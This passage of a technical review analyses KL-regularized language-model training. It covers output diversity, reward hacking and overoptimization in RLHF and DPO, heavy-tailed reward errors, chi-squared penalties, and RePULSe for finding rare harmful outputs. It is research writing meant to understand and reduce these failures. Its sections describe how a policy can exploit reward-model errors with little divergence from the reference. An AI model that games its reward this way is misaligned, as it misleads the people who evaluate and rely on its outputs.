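| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the initial model already had a diversity score of 0.91, and staying close to it preserved that diversity without lowering Pass@8. On MathIR, the penalty kept more diversity than replay did, but the model solved far fewer problems. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a general explanation: a KL penalty preserves useful diversity if the base model is already capable, but holds back learning if it is weak.

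*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) notes that changing β doesn't even out the probabilities of two good responses with equal rewards but very different reference probabilities, because π* only tilts the reference by the reward. If the reference gives two correct responses probabilities of 20% and 0.2%, the odds between them stay at 100 to 1 whatever β is. Rewards that only mark answers as right or wrong create this situation whenever a problem has several correct solutions.

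GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that the target gives high probability to all the high-quality responses. Adding β·log 100 to the reward of the rarer response makes the two equally likely under π*, and at β = 0.1 that is only 0.46. The adjustment must be limited to responses that are already good enough, or it would also promote rare bad ones. They report that their method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules. It worked with either direction of the KL penalty, including in cases where neither worked without the adjustment.

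## Does mass-covering training resist reward hacking or keep harmful outputs?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward-model score without improving the quality the score is supposed to measure. For example, a summarizer might score higher by writing longer summaries that readers don't find any better. Researchers also call this overoptimization, especially when quality falls as training continues.

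A mass-covering policy concentrates less probability on the few responses that the reward model may overrate. But it may also keep some probability on responses that the target policy nearly excludes, and some of those may be harmful.

### Hedging against an overrated response

Suppose the reward model in the two-token example scores 00 and 11 equally, but 00 is a wrong answer. The target then gives a right answer 49% of the time and the forward fit 25%. The reverse fit gives a right answer either 95% of the time or almost never, depending on which peak it fits. If each peak is equally likely, the average over many training runs is 48%.

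Covering therefore protects against the worst outcome but doesn't improve the average. In this example it lowers the average, because half of the forward fit's responses are mismatches. The two peaks are also unlikely to tie. If the reward model scores 00 even slightly above 11, the best reverse fit concentrates on 00, the wrong answer.

### What a bad tail costs

Take a policy that matches the target except that it moves a fraction α of its probability into a region where the target has only q. If q is much smaller than α, the two divergences are approximately

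forward KL ≈ −log(1 − α),

reverse KL ≈ α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log(1 − α).

| Difference from the target | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of probability where the target has 10⁻⁸ | 0.010 | 0.128 |
| 0.01% of probability where the target has 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 10⁻⁸ of probability where the target has 1% | 0.128 | 0.010 |

In the top row, one in a hundred of the policy's responses comes from a region that the target would almost never use. Reverse KL is about 13 times as large as forward KL in this case. Forward KL hardly depends on how unlikely the region is under the target. If q were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, forward KL would still be 0.01 nats, while reverse KL would be about 2.2. In the bottom row, the policy nearly drops a good region, and the two values swap, so forward KL is larger.

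However, even the reverse penalty is small. By the identity for J, 0.128 nats at β = 0.1 lowers the regularized reward by only 0.013, which a slight improvement elsewhere could outweigh. In the middle row, one response in 10,000 comes from the excluded region, which could mean 100 harmful answers per million queries, yet both penalties are below 0.001 nats. A reverse fit is therefore better at removing frequent bad responses, but neither divergence penalizes rare ones much.

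### When the target itself is wrong

Both arguments depend on the target being good and the fit being imperfect. If the reward model scores a response too highly, π* also gives it too much probability, and a policy that fits π* perfectly reproduces the error whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL.

Suppose the earlier 1-in-10,000 response received its high reward by mistake. At β = 0.1, the target produces that response about 69% of the time, so a policy that covers the target will also produce it. When the policy starts at the reference, the exact forward-KL gradient on the response's logit is 0.69, while the reverse-KL gradient is 0.001. A forward fit with access to the whole target would therefore learn this exploit much faster. In practice, both kinds of method could miss it for a long time, because samples from the reference rarely contain it.

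The target π* doesn't eliminate harmful responses either, because it gives some probability to any response the reference can produce, unless that response has a reward of minus infinity. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses are harmful and have rewards 1 lower than the rest. About 0.5 per million of the target's responses are then harmful at β = 0.1, and about 1,400 per million at β = 0.5. The rewards and β set this rate, and fitting the target more closely can't bring the trained policy's rate below it.

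### Overoptimization without a reward model

In RLHF, the policy can find responses outside the reward model's training data and exploit errors in their scores. DPO has no separate reward model, but the quality of its policy's responses can decline in a similar way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* for DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

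For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. When β was small enough to allow large movements, the 6.9B models usually performed best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none at 6.9B, which is consistent with its finite target for each pair.

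The curves approximately follow a formula that earlier work had fitted to RLHF:

R(d) = d·(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

R is the win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. The win rate peaks where the derivative is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results don't establish that the curve has this exact form.

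Training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was strongly related to the win rate. IPO's accuracy was weakly and positively related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Correcting for response length changed the curves but did not remove the decline, so length was not the only feature the models exploited.

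Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the preference data, which constrain the policy so little that probability can move to responses outside the data. They also plot win rates against what they call "forward KL", here meaning KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which they estimate from the average fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses. Win rates rose at first as this quantity grew, so the summaries improved even as the chosen responses became somewhat less likely.

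The expected DPO loss is a forward KL between label distributions, but this did not prevent overoptimization. However, all three losses use pairs with a single label each, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a forward fit to the full target would behave.

### Comparing the reward model with another judge

Ji and colleagues saw cases of overoptimization despite the KL penalty. They concede that an accurate reward model matters more for PPO and EXO than for mass-covering methods, because PPO and EXO seek the modes that the reward model defines.

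They judged each method with both the reward model and GPT-4, which allows a rough check of this. Reward hacking should make the win rate higher under the reward model than under GPT-4. The table shows win rates against the responses labelers chose. The DPO and EXO rows are the versions trained on four scored responses per prompt, so they fit the same target but with opposite directions of KL.

| Method | Summaries, reward model (%) | Summaries, GPT-4 (%) | Gap | Dialogue, reward model (%) | Dialogue, GPT-4 (%) | Gap |
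|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (forward) | 39.8 | 41.0 | −1.2 | 81.3 | 49.0 | 32.3 |
| EXO (reverse) | 76.4 | 64.0 | 12.4 | 87.2 | 60.0 | 27.2 |
| PPO (reverse) | 58.3 | 52.0 | 6.3 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 22.0 |
| Best-of-128 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 15.8 | 98.2 | 63.0 | 35.2 |

The gap is larger for the reverse-KL methods on summaries, as the concession would suggest, but larger for the forward method on dialogue. EXO also beats DPO on both tasks according to GPT-4, so its higher reward-model scores reflect some real improvement. The gaps are only a crude measure of hacking, since the two judges may use different criteria and the GPT-4 samples were small. Still, they don't consistently indicate that the forward fit was more resistant.

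Best-of-128 has the largest gap on both tasks. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its excessive exploitation of the reward model and its neglect of the distance from the supervised model. But choosing the best of 128 samples makes any response at most 128 times as likely as before, which limits its KL divergence from the supervised model to log 128, or about 4.9 nats. A policy can apparently exploit a reward model without moving far in KL.

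### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that in extreme cases a policy can exploit the reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. They write the reward model's score as the true utility plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

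The proof raises the probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to about 1/t, up to a constant factor. Those responses are rare, but their scores are high enough to raise the average score by a fixed amount. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability above t | Heavy tail: gain in average score | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Exponential tail: gain in average score | Exponential tail: KL (nats) |
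|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

For the same gain, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows with the heavy tail, but stays at about 1 nat with the exponential tail. If the high scores come from errors, the policy's true utility hardly changes, because at least 99.9% of its responses are distributed almost as before.

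Changing the direction of the fit can't solve this problem. When scores are heavy-tailed, Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference, is infinite for every β, so π* doesn't exist. A real language model has a limited context and so a finite number of possible responses, which makes Z finite. But if the scores look heavy-tailed over a wide enough range, π* puts most of its probability on the responses with the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, and the quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues are bounded.

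With light-tailed errors, the result depends on whether the errors are independent of utility. If they are, and utility has no upper limit, lowering β enough makes true utility arbitrarily high. Without independence, even errors that average zero at every level of utility can prevent this. In one example, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then almost always belong to mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average utility of responses above a rising threshold tends to zero. The limit should instead be 1, because the normal tail favors responses at the upper end of the mediocre range, but in either case further optimization stops helping.

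To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence but raise the average score by less than 0.03. They caution that a stronger search might find worse exploits, and that light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

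Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the hacking researchers observe with such models. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility is a more likely cause, since pursuing high errors may also bring out features that people dislike.

### A stronger penalty against overrated responses

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak and proposes adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio π_θ/π_ref instead of its logarithm. The paper's chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2, where C is the average of this ratio over the policy's own responses. If a policy puts 1% of its probability on a response that has probability 10⁻⁸ under the reference, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.13 nats, but C is about 10,000 and the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000.

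Their method, χPO, replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

and also clips the margin. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty and the extra z from the chi-squared penalty. In DPO, making a response ten times as likely always adds the same amount to its implicit reward. In χPO, going from 1 to 10 times the reference probability adds about 11β, while going from 100 to 1,000 times adds about 902β. Much smaller increases in probability are thus enough to fit the same preferences.

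This changes the target policy but keeps the direction of the fit the same. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under both penalties can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000. The overrated response that had 69% of the probability under π* gets 0.09% under both penalties. If its high reward were correct, however, χPO would miss most of the benefit unless β were far smaller.

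The new penalty doesn't help in the same way with harmful responses. In the example where 1% of the reference's responses are harmful, the χPO target still produces about 1.3 harmful responses per million at β = 0.1, compared with 0.5 per million under π*. This is because the chi-squared term limits how far a probability can rise, but the logarithm still determines how far it falls.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any comparison policy, a suitable β keeps χPO's shortfall in average true reward to at most the order of

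V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(N/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, N is the number of candidate policies, V bounds the differences in χPO's implicit rewards, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C is calculated only for the comparison policy. Known guarantees for DPO instead depend on the largest C among all candidate policies, so one candidate far from the data weakens the bound. If that candidate has a C of 10,000 and the comparison policy has a C of 1, this factor makes the bound 100 times larger. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds its private and robust method on χPO instead of DPO because of this difference.

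The guarantee holds only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the responses come from the reference policy, and the candidate policies include the ideal one for the combined penalty. The factor e^(2R) is 7.4 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound can be very loose. The best β also depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

The same paper examines a more direct form of mass-covering, which adds a supervised term to the DPO loss to keep responses from the reference probable. Earlier work proved a similar guarantee for this combination, but only if the set of policies is convex, which isn't the case for language models. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. The supervised term may still help in practice, as it did on mathematics problems, but the theory doesn't support relying on it to prevent reward hacking.

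### Finding rare harmful outputs

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy samples it. As training makes such responses rarer, there are fewer samples of them to learn from. If 1 in 10,000 responses is bad, only about one in ten batches of 1,000 samples would contain a bad response.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a second model to find bad responses. Its method, RePULSe, tilts the current policy toward low rewards, the reverse of the usual target. If a bad response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tilt multiplies its weight by 22,000, it makes up 69% of the tilted distribution. The second model learns to imitate this distribution. The main policy is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and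 also trained to give lower probability to the responses the second model finds.

The second model minimizes a mass-covering KL divergence. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction to find as many kinds of bad output as possible, whereas a policy that answers users may need only one or a few good modes. Mass-covering helps to remove harmful outputs here because it applies to the search for them, not to the policy itself.

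The simplest test of RePULSe trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. This left few enough possible completions to calculate the exact probability of a swear word or other listed term. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first, then little further. RePULSe lowered it much more, with nearly the same average reward.

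They then trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts, and counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between regularized reward and the rate of bad responses, particularly where that rate was low. It also seemed to resist attacks that add an optimized suffix to the prompt, although that test used only ten prompts. Because RePULSe needs samples from both models, it made half as many policy updates as the baselines.

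The advantage depended on training close to convergence. When a weaker KL penalty left more room for improvement, baselines with twice as many updates did better. Zhao and colleagues leave larger models and longer responses to future work. They also warn that the second model could cause harm if someone leaked or stole it.

RePULSe also relies on the reward model giving bad responses low scores. If a harmful response gets a high score, the tilt makes the second model less likely to sample it, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce it.
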